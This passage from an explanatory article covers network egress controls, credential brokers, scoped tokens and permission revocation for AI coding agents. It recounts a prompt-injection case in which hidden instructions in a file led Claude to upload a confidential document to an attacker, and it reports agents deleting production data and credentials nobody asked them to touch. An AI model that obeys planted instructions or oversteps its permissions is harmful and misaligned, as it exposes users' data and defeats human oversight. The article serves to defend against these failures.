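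A proxy has to decrypt the traffic to compare the two names. It presents its own certificate to the program in the sandbox, reads the request, and encrypts it again for the real site. This also lets it check the page address, the account and the operation. Anthropic's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, but users can substitute one that does. Codex has a limited mode that permits only request methods meant for reading. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that this mode disables one type of encrypted tunnel because the proxy can't check whether the requests inside are read-only. Decryption also breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate.

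Finally, the registry may redirect the package manager to another address. The proxy has to check that address as a new request, or an approved site could redirect the package manager to an unapproved one. Redirected downloads also fail if the list of approved sites omits the new host. CodeRabbit, which makes a code-review tool, warns its users that GitHub can redirect release downloads to other hosts, and that these hosts may change.

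This applies only to traffic that goes through the proxy. Claude Code's web fetching tool and file tools follow permission rules instead, so a developer who limits the sandbox to two hosts has to write a separate rule for web fetching.

### The Claude Cowork case

A proxy that checks only the host name doesn't control whose account a request uses, what the request does, or what data it carries. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this risk in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Cowork's virtual machine blocked most of the internet but allowed `api.anthropic.com`, which the product needs to work.

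In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and adds a file found online. The file looks like a set of instructions for analysing such documents, but it also contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude follows them and uploads the largest document without asking the user for approval. The upload goes through Anthropic's file-upload service with the attacker's access key, and the proxy allows it because the destination is on its list of allowed destinations. The document, which includes financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account.

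The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a small model. In a second test, PromptArmor got Claude Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting prompt injection, to upload customer records in the same way. The weakness was older than Cowork. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in the claude.ai chat product, and PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged his report without fixing the problem. After the new disclosure, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

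Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key even though the destination is the same. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from somewhere else. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But because the check runs on the same machine as the code it restricts, a process that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with it.

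Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly", while PromptArmor blames known isolation flaws. The accounts are compatible because the proxy correctly enforced a rule that was too broad. Anthropic also says that its model-level defences couldn't have helped because they had nothing unusual to catch. That seems too strong for this case, since the instruction came from hidden text in a document, which training against prompt injection is supposed to handle.

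### What an allowlist entry permits

Anthropic used to treat the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that allowing a domain permits every function the session can reach through it. Checking what a host lets the session do is therefore more useful to a developer than checking who runs it, because a trustworthy company's host may still let strangers receive data.

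PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to sites that coding agents often need. Anyone can open a free npm account and publish packages, so a compromised session can publish private data where the attacker can read it. GitHub similarly lets users create public repositories and short shared files. The table compares what the example repair needs with what a whole-domain entry allows.

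| Allowed destination | What the repair needs | What else the entry allows | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Read one repository, push one branch, open one pull request | Write to other repositories; upload code to an attacker's account | Permit those operations on that repository only |
| npm registry | Perhaps download a few packages | Publish a package containing private code | Permit downloads only, or use a company mirror that accepts no uploads |
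| All Amazon cloud addresses | Nothing | Upload to storage that any Amazon customer controls | Leave them out, or name one exact host |

Removing the GitHub and npm tokens from the laptop's sandbox doesn't close these routes, because an attacker can supply a token along with the instructions, as in the Cowork case. Allowing only read requests helps more, since publishing a package requires a write. But a read request can still carry data in its address, and PromptArmor points out that some online forms accept submissions that way. *Tracekit Box* identifies a similar problem with the public proxy for Go packages, which fetches from whatever host a package name specifies and so can relay data to a site that isn't on the list.

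Claude Code's cloud sessions restrict GitHub access more narrowly. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, a dedicated proxy lets a session push only to its current working branch and use GitHub's API only for repositories attached to the session. This is close to Lampson's idea of letting the customer determine what enters a legitimate channel. However, the agent still chooses what code goes on the branch, so a push can publish a secret if the repository is public.

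### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box*, an open-source system, is designed to check everything that leaves an agent's machine and record each decision. Each job runs in a small virtual machine that has no network card and communicates with a program on the host through a few fixed channels. The host program handles commands started from outside, network connections, and the finished changes to the project. Before it acts on any of these, a separate signer applies a policy and signs the decision. Code in the virtual machine can't reach the signer, and if the signer stops responding, the host program refuses new commands and connections.

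A connection to an unlisted destination waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it. When the job ends, the agent's edits come back as a patch, and the signer decides on each file before the host writes any of them. Changes to files that control build runners or later agent sessions also need the operator's explicit consent. This guards against some of the delayed harm that an ordinary file sandbox misses, but not against harmful code in a test.

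The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on real hardware. In those checks, it installed a Python package from an approved registry, held a request to an unlisted site until the request failed, and refused a request to the cloud metadata address. In a separate demonstration, the signer made 46 decisions, seven about commands and 39 about connections. Its default rules flagged all 39 connections, including routine package downloads, so a reviewer could not have used the flags to pick out a suspicious one. The flags also don't block connections.

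The developer also fed large numbers of malformed inputs to the code that reads data from the virtual machine and outside servers, and found nine flaws, six of them in the network proxy. The most serious could have let the proxy send a real credential to one site while the signed record named another. The developer has fixed all nine. The proxy was also the part that failed in Cowork, so proxies probably deserve more scrutiny than virtual machines.

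These results show that the exits work as designed in representative cases. No one has yet put a capable agent inside the virtual machine and told it to get out, and the developer hasn't measured the delay each decision adds. The signed record can prove that nobody altered an entry after signing, but it covers what programs did inside the virtual machine only when they used an exit. On most encrypted connections, the proxy can read the data's destination but not its contents.

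### Default network access in cloud agents

Cloud coding agents run on a vendor's machines, so the vendor sets the default rules for internet access. These defaults range from no access to unrestricted access, according to Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, GitHub's firewall guide, Cursor's *Security & Network*, Google's *FAQ* for its agent Jules, and Mistral's description of its sandbox.

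| Cloud agent | Default access while the agent works | Exceptions and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | Set-up scripts have full internet access before the agent starts |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own services and a recommended list, mainly package and container registries | The firewall doesn't cover tool servers or set-up steps |
| Claude Code in the cloud | A long list of registries, code hosts, cloud services and developer sites | Connectors use Anthropic's servers and aren't subject to the list |
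| Cursor cloud agents | Any site | Cursor warns that an attacker could trick the agent into uploading code |
| Google Jules | Internet access | Google advises the same precautions as on a shared computer |
| Mistral's coding agent | Outbound internet access, managed by Mistral | The access is for packages, documentation and outside services |

Claude Code's default list includes every address under `amazonaws.com`, as well as GitLab and Bitbucket, which also host strangers' accounts. PromptArmor warns against such broad Amazon entries. Cursor, which uploads screenshots to one Amazon storage address, similarly tells customers to allow that exact address because a wildcard would open every storage area in the region. Anthropic's cloud proxy also filters content and blocks malicious requests, which may catch some misuse, but Anthropic doesn't report how much.

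Default network access can differ between one vendor's products. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a sandbox with no outside network access until the customer sets an allowlist, whereas Google's Jules starts with internet access.

The table compares documented rules, and a strict rule can still have flaws. GitHub says that sophisticated attacks may bypass its firewall. The firewall also helps with detection, because when it blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request that shows the address and the command that tried to reach it.

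### Leaks and harm that remain

Data can still leave in traffic that the rules permit, as it did in the two encoded leaks in Commey's 74-attack test. A program can also leak data by varying the timing of its requests, without changing their contents.

Lampson's less demanding remedy, limiting the capacity of these channels, protects large files much better than keys. An Amazon secret key has 40 characters, or about 240 bits. At one bit per second, a covert channel would leak the key in four minutes, but would need about 250 years to leak a one-gigabyte customer database.

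Some harm, such as deleting the project's files, requires no outgoing data. An agent can also plant code in a test that sends out credentials when a colleague runs the test, over a connection that does not go through the original session's egress proxy.

### The cost of a strict list

Package installation fails in Claude Code's cloud sessions when network access is set to "None". Some tools don't work through the proxy even when the allowlist permits the site, including, according to Anthropic, the JavaScript package manager Bun. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take trial and error, so it offers a ready-made list of about 70. That list includes `github.com` and `google.com`, so it permits far more than package downloads.

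Codex's cloud service avoids much of this conflict by separating installation from the agent's work. Set-up scripts fetch packages with full internet access, and the service then disconnects the network before the agent starts. A malicious package could still connect anywhere while it installs, but if the agent later reads a malicious comment, it has no connection through which to send data. This works less well when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package.

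Documentation sites are harder to list in advance, because an unfamiliar error may lead the agent to one nobody anticipated. Allowing read requests to any site would solve that, but it would also let the agent leak private data by putting it in the URLs it requests. Asking the developer to approve each new site is safer only if the developer reads the prompts, and an unattended agent has to wait for an answer.

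A strict list should barely hinder the agent in fixing the failing test. The developer can install the project's packages first, then limit the session's network access to the model's provider and a GitHub proxy that accepts only one branch of one repository. If the repair needs a newer package, the agent can report the package's name and version, and the developer can install it without giving the session access to the registry.

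## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach and narrowing what they permit

To finish the repair, the session needs a GitHub credential to push a branch and open a pull request. If the developer makes the laptop's GitHub token available again, a compromised session can send it to a stranger or use it from inside the sandbox for something the developer never asked for.

### Theft and misuse in place

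A thief can use a stolen credential from another computer until it expires or someone revokes it, even after the agent is closed or its virtual machine is deleted. An attacker who instead uses the credential through the agent has to keep steering the agent, and every request has to pass the session's network rules. This access ends with the session, unless the session has created something that outlasts it, such as a new key.

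Some controls prevent the theft of a credential but not its misuse. For example, many developers load their SSH key into a helper program that signs login requests without revealing the key. A compromised session that can contact the helper can't copy the key, but it can request a signature and log in to any machine that accepts the key.

### Does the sandbox or the credential set the damage?

*Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, published by the authorisation company Permit.io, argues that the damage an agent can do depends on what its credentials permit. If an agent has a token that can merge code and start a production release, it can do both through ordinary calls that the services accept, without escaping its sandbox. A company can therefore isolate the machine perfectly and still give the agent an administrator's powers if it neglects authorisation (deciding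 what the holder of a credential may do).

According to NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes analysis of machine credentials, a coding agent working for the company PocketOS found a token for the hosting service Railway in the codebase. The token permitted far more than it should have, and the agent deleted the production data and its backups in nine seconds. Hiding the usual credential files in the home folder might not have helped, because the token was in the codebase. A network rule could have blocked Railway if the task didn't need it. A token without permission to delete production data would have prevented the deletion whether or not the task needed Railway.

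Permit.io goes further and predicts that most damaging incidents will involve misuse of authorised access. It gives no incident count to support this, and it sells products meant to prevent such misuse.

Narrow permissions work only if the agent can't find broader ones. If the developer gives the agent a new token for one repository but no sandbox, the agent can still open `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` and use the old token for all 40 repositories. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The agent can also do harm without credentials, for example by deleting the developer's documents or adding a command to a shell startup file.

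Permit.io itself calls sandboxing necessary, so the two sides differ mainly about where companies should focus. The right focus depends on what a company has already done. A stronger virtual machine adds little if the session inside it holds a production login. Companies that run the agent directly on a laptop, without a sandbox, likewise gain little from narrowing its token.

### How a credential broker works

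A credential broker is a component outside the sandbox that holds the real credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. For the repair, it would work like this:

1. Before the session starts, the developer or the company gives the broker the GitHub token and a rule. The rule names one repository, one branch and two operations: pushing to the branch and opening a pull request.
2. The harness gives the sandbox a stand-in for the token. This can be a placeholder, a meaningless string that sits where the token would normally go, or a session token that only the broker accepts.
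3. The agent runs `git push`, and the request leaves the sandbox with the stand-in attached.
4. The broker works out which session sent the request, then checks the service, the operation and the target against the rule. It refuses a push to any other repository.
5. The broker replaces the stand-in with the real token and sends the request to GitHub.
6. It records the call and passes GitHub's answer back to the agent.

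A compromised session can send the stand-in token to a stranger, but GitHub won't accept it. The broker also has to keep the real token from returning to the session, since a service might repeat a credential in an error message. *Tracekit Box* therefore removes the secret and several encoded forms of it from responses. It also refuses any project file that contains the secret's value before a job starts.

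### The git proxy in Claude Code on the web

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers and is designed to keep git credentials and signing keys out of that sandbox. The ordinary git program in the sandbox logs in with a separate, purpose-made credential to a proxy that limits pushes to the session's working branch. If the credential and the request pass its checks, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

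The credential inside the sandbox is close to what Hardy proposed for the Tymshare compiler. It represents permission to work on a particular branch, so the session can't combine a broad permission with a name it chooses. Even if someone copied the credential and reached the proxy from elsewhere, the proxy would apply the same checks.

The proxy can check branches only because Anthropic wrote it to parse git's requests. To protect its cloud provider and package registry in the same way, a company would need a broker that can parse the requests each one receives. *Tracekit Box* is more general. An operator ties each secret to exact host names and one request header, and the host's proxy inserts the secret there. This works with almost any web service, but the proxy doesn't check what the agent asks the service to do. If the operator gave the proxy the laptop's existing GitHub token, a compromised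 session couldn't steal the token but could still change all 40 repositories.

### How a broker becomes a confused deputy

In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, an interview by Zorz (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, describes several ways a credential proxy can go wrong. The most obvious is that it attaches its credential to any request the agent makes. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing file. The stranger who wrote the planted comment has no access to the company's repositories, but the proxy does, and it acts on whatever the agent's session sends.

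A broker that checks each request can still approve one repository while GitHub acts on another, if the two read the repository's name from different parts of the request. The same kind of flaw occurs when a file name leads to a different file. A broker that serves many sessions also has to tell them apart, or one session may use a permission that belongs to another. Thakker adds that agents that share one credential behind the broker all look the same in the service's logs.

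Thakker also warns that keeping a vault on the same host as the agent only moves the secret. That is true when both run under the same user account, since the agent can then probably read the vault's files or memory, but it seems too strong when a virtual machine separates them. Anthropic keeps Claude Cowork's credentials in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, and gives the virtual machine a token that lasts only for that session and has fewer rights. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own.

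More broadly, Thakker argues that a broker concentrates authority. A company that puts the credentials of 200 developers behind one broker replaces 200 laptops worth attacking with one server that is a much more valuable target. The server is easier to defend because it runs a small program and never has to execute untrusted test suites, but a flaw in it affects all 200 developers at once.

### Narrowing a GitHub token

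If the real credential behind the broker is far too broad, the broker's rule is the only limit on what the agent can do. Narrowing the credential adds a limit that GitHub enforces even if the broker fails.

GitHub's older personal access tokens come with a few wide scopes. The one named `repo` covers every repository the user can reach. A fine-grained token covers only the repositories the developer selects, and its permissions are separate settings for reading or writing each kind of data. The repair needs one repository with these permissions:

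- Contents: read and write, to fetch the code and push the branch.
- Pull requests: read and write, to open the pull request.
- Metadata: read, which GitHub adds automatically.

Leaving permissions off the token also limits what the agent can do. It can't change the files that define what GitHub's build system runs unless the token has the separate workflows permission, and it needs the administration permission to add a deploy key, an SSH key that gives lasting access to a repository.

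Even with these settings, a token that can push the repair can also push to other branches and merge a pull request, because GitHub doesn't limit the contents permission to one branch. Thakker recommends giving an agent that changes infrastructure permission to propose a change but not to apply it. A GitHub token can't enforce that separation alone, so the company also needs a branch rule, such as one that requires a colleague's approval before any merge, or a broker that refuses requests to merge.

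Developers create fine-grained tokens by hand on a web page. Few will do that for a ten-minute task, so they are likely to make one token with broad permissions and keep it for months. A GitHub App is more practical for a company. The company installs the app on chosen repositories, and software can then request a new token for each session. Each token expires after one hour and can be limited to one of those repositories and a subset of the app's permissions. The app authenticates with a private key that can produce tokens for every repository where the app is installed, so this key has to stay outside the sandbox.

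### Temporary cloud credentials

The failing test needs no cloud access, so it is best to give the agent no cloud credentials for it. But suppose the developer asks an agent to find out why a production service keeps crashing. The agent would then need access to that service's logs.

Amazon's cloud lets a user take on a role, a named set of permissions, and receive temporary keys for it. The keys last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, with one hour as the default. Whoever requests them can attach a session policy, a further list of what these particular keys may do. The keys then permit only what both the role and the session policy allow:

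permissions of the keys = permissions of the role ∩ permissions in the session policy

If the role has full production rights and the policy allows only `logs:GetLogEvents` on one service's logs, the agent can read those logs and do nothing else. If the policy lists something the role lacks, the keys don't gain it. (Build jobs can get temporary keys in a similar way, by presenting an identity token instead of a stored secret.)

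A program outside the sandbox has to request the temporary keys. If the agent holds the developer's full login, it can request keys without the session policy or use the login itself. Thakker gives the same warning about refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens. GitHub Apps that act for a user commonly have an access token that lasts eight hours and a refresh token that lasts six months, so an agent that holds both effectively has a six-month credential.

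How much a short lifetime helps also depends on scope. Keys that expire in 15 minutes don't limit an agent much if it can use them to create a new user with permanent keys.

### What a short lifetime can't stop

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex, whose cloud tasks ran in containers that copied a repository and logged in to GitHub with short-lived tokens. Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, found that Codex didn't properly check some text from GitHub before using it in a command. Someone who controlled that text could run their own command in the container and take the token.

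OpenAI had patched the flaw by February 2026, and Phantom Labs published its findings in March. The model's judgement played no part, because the harness mishandled the text. The container didn't protect the token, which was inside it, and the token's short lifetime helped only a little. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers automated the attack well enough to compromise several users of the same repository, and an attacker could conceivably steal and use a token before it expired. Developing the attack was a long and complex project.

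An hour can be long enough for a thief to copy every repository a token can reach. If the 40 repositories average 500 megabytes each, a program downloading 10 megabytes a second copies all 20 gigabytes in about 33 minutes. In that case, cutting the token's life from a year to an hour protects none of them, while limiting its scope to one repository protects the other 39. A short lifetime is more useful against a thief who finds the token in a log the next day.

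According to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*, OpenAI's fix included both token controls and stronger input checks. A broker that kept the real token outside the container would probably have limited the theft further, because the injected command would have found only a placeholder.

### Tokens that work only with a key

GitHub tokens, like most others, are bearer tokens, so a service accepts them from anyone who presents them. RFC 9449, an internet standard from 2023, describes an alternative called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession). It extends OAuth, the widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to their account on another service without sharing their password.

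The program creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. Each later request carries the token and a new signed proof containing the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks that the signature matches the key whose fingerprint is in the token and that the proof fits the request. Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce the next proof without the private key.

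*Back to the Future* recommends DPoP to reduce many kinds of token theft. How much it helps a coding agent depends on where the private key is. If the key is in a file inside the sandbox, a compromised session can send out both the key and the token. If a program outside the sandbox keeps the key and signs on request, the session can't copy the key but can still request signatures. It could also request proofs in advance and send them to someone else, so the standard lets a service require each proof to include a fresh value that the service supplies.

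The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so the service can confirm that the holder of the key meant to send something to that address, but not what they meant to send. Key-bound tokens therefore deal with theft, while scopes and brokers are still needed to limit misuse that doesn't involve stealing the token. Key-bound tokens also work only where the issuer and the service both support them.

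### Recording who acts for whom

If an agent uses the developer's token, a service can't tell the agent's requests from the developer's. RFC 8693, published in 2020, defines a way to exchange tokens for a new one that identifies both parties. The software around the agent sends an issuer two tokens, one for the developer and one for the agent, and can request a new token for a particular service with a smaller scope. In the new token, the `sub` field identifies the developer and the `act` field identifies the agent.

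The standard calls this delegation, as opposed to impersonation, in which the new token names only the developer and the service can't tell the agent from the developer. The developer's token can also list in advance who may act for them. If the agent passes the job to another agent, the next token can record the whole chain by nesting one `act` field inside another. Services base their decision on the developer and the current agent, and the earlier agents are listed only for information.

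Recording the delegation chain doesn't by itself narrow the permissions at each step, because the standard leaves their scope to the issuer's policy. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent anyone from adding permissions when passing them on. It also notes that a model may still choose the initial scope. If a compromised agent requests access to all 40 repositories and the issuer agrees, the cryptography enforces a limit that is far too wide.

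Companies also need to keep the record of each grant. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), an agent schedules a data export, and the company then withdraws its grant to the agent's manager. The export should stop if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may go ahead if the agent also had a grant of its own. Until the withdrawal, a list of current permissions is the same in both cases.

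Choi and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 16 such pairs. With only a short extract of the events, the models answered both halves correctly in at most two pairs. When a trusted system also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. This suggests that an agent's own memory is a poor place to keep permissions. It doesn't show that models reason badly about permissions, because the extracts could leave out the grant that mattered.

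### An account for the agent, or an extension of the developer

A company has to decide whether the agent uses the developer's account, as it does on the example laptop, or gets its own.

Treating the agent as an extension of the developer is much less work than giving it separate accounts. The agent can never do more than the developer, and when the developer leaves the company, closing one account ends the agent's access too. If 200 developers each use agents for five kinds of work, with a separate account for each, the company has 1,000 more accounts, and each needs an owner, permissions and someone to close it. Forgotten accounts are the kind of loose credential that NIST warns an agent might find. *Back to the Future* also acknowledges that many developers prefer to work locally, where a central register of agents is hard to maintain.

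The first reason to give an agent its own account is attribution. When an agent uses the developer's account, the logs can't show which of them deleted a database. According to NIST's post, this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who took an action. An innocent developer can't prove they didn't do it, and a malicious one can blame the agent. A separate account also lets the company cut off a compromised agent while the developer keeps working. Some limits are only possible if a service can distinguish the two. For example, GitHub can't enforce a branch rule that forbids agents to merge if the agent is logged in as an engineer.

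Excess rights are a problem for both arrangements. The extension inherits access to the developer's 40 repositories. A single account shared by every developer's agent may be worse, since it needs access to every repository that any of them works on, say, 300. A junior developer could then ask the agent for code from a repository they aren't allowed to open, and the agent would fetch it. The agent would again be a confused deputy, this time without a stranger's comment to trigger it.

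A separate account can also weaken code review. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but if the agent opens one under its own name, the developer who gave it the task may be able to approve it. One person could then satisfy a rule meant to require two. To prevent this, the company has to count the developer as an author too.

### Using both identities

Most recent proposals combine the two arrangements. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person has granted the permissions it is using. The credentials build on OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, so that services can keep most of their existing systems.

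South and colleagues put limits in the credential because an instruction in a prompt is too easy to defeat. In their example of a holiday-booking agent, the user could paste a credit card number into the conversation and ask the agent to respect a budget, but then only the model would be enforcing the budget. They would instead store the card with the booking service and have the service enforce a spending limit. For the repair, the equivalent is to have GitHub deny the agent access to other repositories instead of asking the agent to leave them alone.

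Thakker's rule is to ask whom the work is for. An agent that sorts support tickets for the whole company should have its own account, with permission to read the queue and change labels. An agent that does a task for one engineer should also have its own identity, but each request should carry the engineer's as well. Permit.io adds the task to the calculation, so that an action goes ahead only if all three sets of permissions include it:

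permitted actions = developer's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

In the running example, the developer can write to 40 repositories. If the company allows agents in 12 of them and the task names one of those 12, the session gets access only to that one. The junior developer's agent can no longer fetch forbidden code, because the junior developer's own permissions also limit the session. GitHub Apps already offer the first two parts. When an app acts for a user, its token can access only what both the app and the user can access, and GitHub shows the app's badge beside the user's picture.

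The combination still attributes actions to accounts, and a prompt injection doesn't change the account. If the agent follows the planted comment and pushes a harmful change to the permitted branch, the log will correctly show the agent acting for the developer, but it won't show the stranger's involvement. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists tracking where prompts and other inputs came from as one possible area of work. That would at least help investigators find the comment.

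Their paper, which NIST published in February 2026, consists mostly of questions, including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how anyone can set the least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By August, *Back to the Future* had taken a position close to Thakker's: agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. Booth (2026) followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

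In September, NIST finished a more general part of the work by issuing final guidelines on protecting access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) summarises them as covering how systems issue, verify and revoke tokens. The agent project is still collecting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, its page at the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs it. (The page uses SI, for super intelligence, where the February paper had AI.) Anthropic also expects that the answer may combine a separate identity with the user's own.

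### The example laptop with each measure

The table shows what a compromised session could do during the repair. In all but the first two rows, a sandbox hides the original credentials. The brokers accept requests only from the sandbox. The row about a key-bound token applies only if GitHub supports such tokens.

| Set-up | GitHub access during the session | Cloud login, publishing token and SSH key | What a stranger could copy and use elsewhere |
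|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop as it stands | 40 repositories | Full use of all three | All four credentials, until they expire or someone revokes them |
| New one-repository token, no sandbox | 40 repositories, through the old token | Full use of all three | All four credentials and the new token |
| All four credentials behind a broker that checks only the service | 40 repositories | Full use of all three | No credentials |
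| One-hour, one-repository token in the sandbox | Every unprotected branch of one repository | No access | The new token, for up to an hour |
| The same token, bound to a key outside the sandbox | Every unprotected branch of one repository | No access | A token that fails without the key |
| The same token behind a broker that also checks operation and target | One branch, and a pull request in the same repository | No access | No credentials |
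| The last set-up, with the agent's identity added | The same, and GitHub can apply stricter rules to agents | No access | No credentials |

The broker that checks only the service prevents every theft in the table, but the session can still do everything it could do before. If the one-hour token leaks, the thief gets access to one repository for at most an hour. A developer who can have only one of them should usually choose the narrow token, especially since GitHub already issues it and there is no broker to write.

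Adding the agent's identity hardly changes what the agent can reach in this example. It helps later, when someone has to work out what happened or revoke the agent's access without stopping the developer's work.

In every row, a compromised session can still push harmful code to the repair branch at any point, although the agent needs permission to push for only a few seconds at the end.

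## Giving authority for one step of a task and taking it back

A program outside the model can give the agent a permission when a step requires it and revoke it when the step ends. A shorter-lived token can't limit the repair session's permission to push in this way, because nobody knows beforehand when the agent will need it.

### Capabilities

Systems that work this way usually build on capabilities, the references Hardy proposed, which both name a resource and carry permission to use it. Under ambient authority, a process can open a file just by naming it. In a capability system, it needs a reference from a trusted component, such as one for reading a single source file. If a planted comment tells the agent where the credentials are, the agent still can't access them without a reference.

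The component that issues a capability can limit it to reading, give it to one agent and not another, or cancel it without changing the developer's account. The agent must not be able to forge a capability, so the component keeps its own record of each one it issues and checks every use against that record.

### Why permission for a whole task is often too much

A permission that lasts for a whole task has to cover every step. Fixing a bug, for example, involves reading the issue, running the tests, editing a file and pushing a branch, so an agent with task-wide permission can already push while it is reading a stranger's comment.

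Even without an attacker, an agent can also misuse permissions that its task doesn't require. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, using four coding agents and six models with approval checks switched off. In one scenario, the developer asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted it.

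In a separate set of 76 scenarios, the researchers gave Claude Code each request twice, once with a statement of what it was allowed to do and once without. The table shows how often the agent did something nobody had asked for.

| Model running in Claude Code | With the statement of scope | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

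The rise from 0.0% to 17.1% amounts to 13 of 76 scenarios, with a model that Anthropic didn't make. The researchers chose those scenarios by hand. When they repeated the MiniMax runs without the statement, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the larger set of 500, where the wording and files also varied, the statement changed the rate by only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. The statement seems to have very little effect in most situations, though a large one in some.

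The harness made a larger difference. With Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing. But *SNARE*, a follow-up by the same group (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found the highest rate of all, 57.2%, in OpenHands running GLM-5. A low rate in one set of tests evidently doesn't make a harness safe with another model. Of 10,000 runs in the follow-up, 19.5% included an unrequested action, though its software was designed to favour the scenarios most likely to cause one.

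Limits enforced outside the model would help only if they were narrow enough. Restricting the agent to deleting two named files would have saved `.env.old`, but letting it delete anything in the folder would not have.

### How PORTICO grants and cancels access

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that sits between the model and its tools. The title refers to temporary permission that stays usable after its purpose has ended. Before a task starts, someone writes a contract that lists the agent's initial permissions, further permissions it may request, events that end them, and actions that are always forbidden.

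The worked example resembles the repair of the failing test. An agent has to pass an optional timeout setting from `src/api.py` to `src/serialization.py`:

1. The session starts with access to `src/api.py`, its test file and the command that runs those tests.
2. The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids it.
3. The agent requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract lists this file as one the agent may ask for, so PORTICO grants the request. On its next turn, the agent receives handles, meaningless labels that each stand for one kind of operation on one file.
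4. The agent uses one handle to read the file and another to edit it. PORTICO checks each handle against its own records first.
5. PORTICO runs the tests, and they pass. The contract says that this ends the grant, so PORTICO cancels the handles and removes them from the agent's tools.
6. The agent tries an old handle again. PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

The model can't end or extend a grant by writing that it has finished. PORTICO accepts only events it can trust, such as the result of a test it ran itself, a change of phase in the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. A compromised session might still delay the end of a grant by leaving the test broken, so a contract needs a second closing event that the agent doesn't control. In the example contract, that event is the end of the current phase.

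Santos-Grueiro states three properties such a system should have. In slightly simplified notation, *V*ₜ is the set of permissions the agent can use at turn *t*, and *J*ₜ is the set of permissions the work justifies at that turn.

- Minimality: *V*ₜ ⊆ *J*ₜ. The agent can use only what the current work justifies.
- Justified expansion: if a permission *a* is not one of the initial permissions, and *a* is in *V*ₜ₊₁ but not in *V*ₜ, then a grant rule matched at turn *t* and *a* ∈ *J*ₜ₊₁. New access arrives only through a grant.
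- Closure: *a* ∉ *V*ₜ for every *t* ≥ *c*, where *c* is the first turn after PORTICO registers the end of *a*'s grant. Access that has ended stays ended.

In the closure property, *a* stands for one particular grant. The agent can regain access to the same file only through a new grant that follows a new trusted event. No program can work out *J*ₜ, what the task truly justifies, so PORTICO enforces the contract's version of it.

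### What the PORTICO tests measure

To isolate the effect of cancelling access, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that starts with the same permissions as PORTICO and makes the same grants at the same turns, but never cancels them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its grant had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed them all. Both systems completed the task in every run. In six scripted cases of a late write, no writes went through with PORTICO, while all six did with the comparison system. The results were the same in six cases with a live model, which covered file writes, git changes and network requests.

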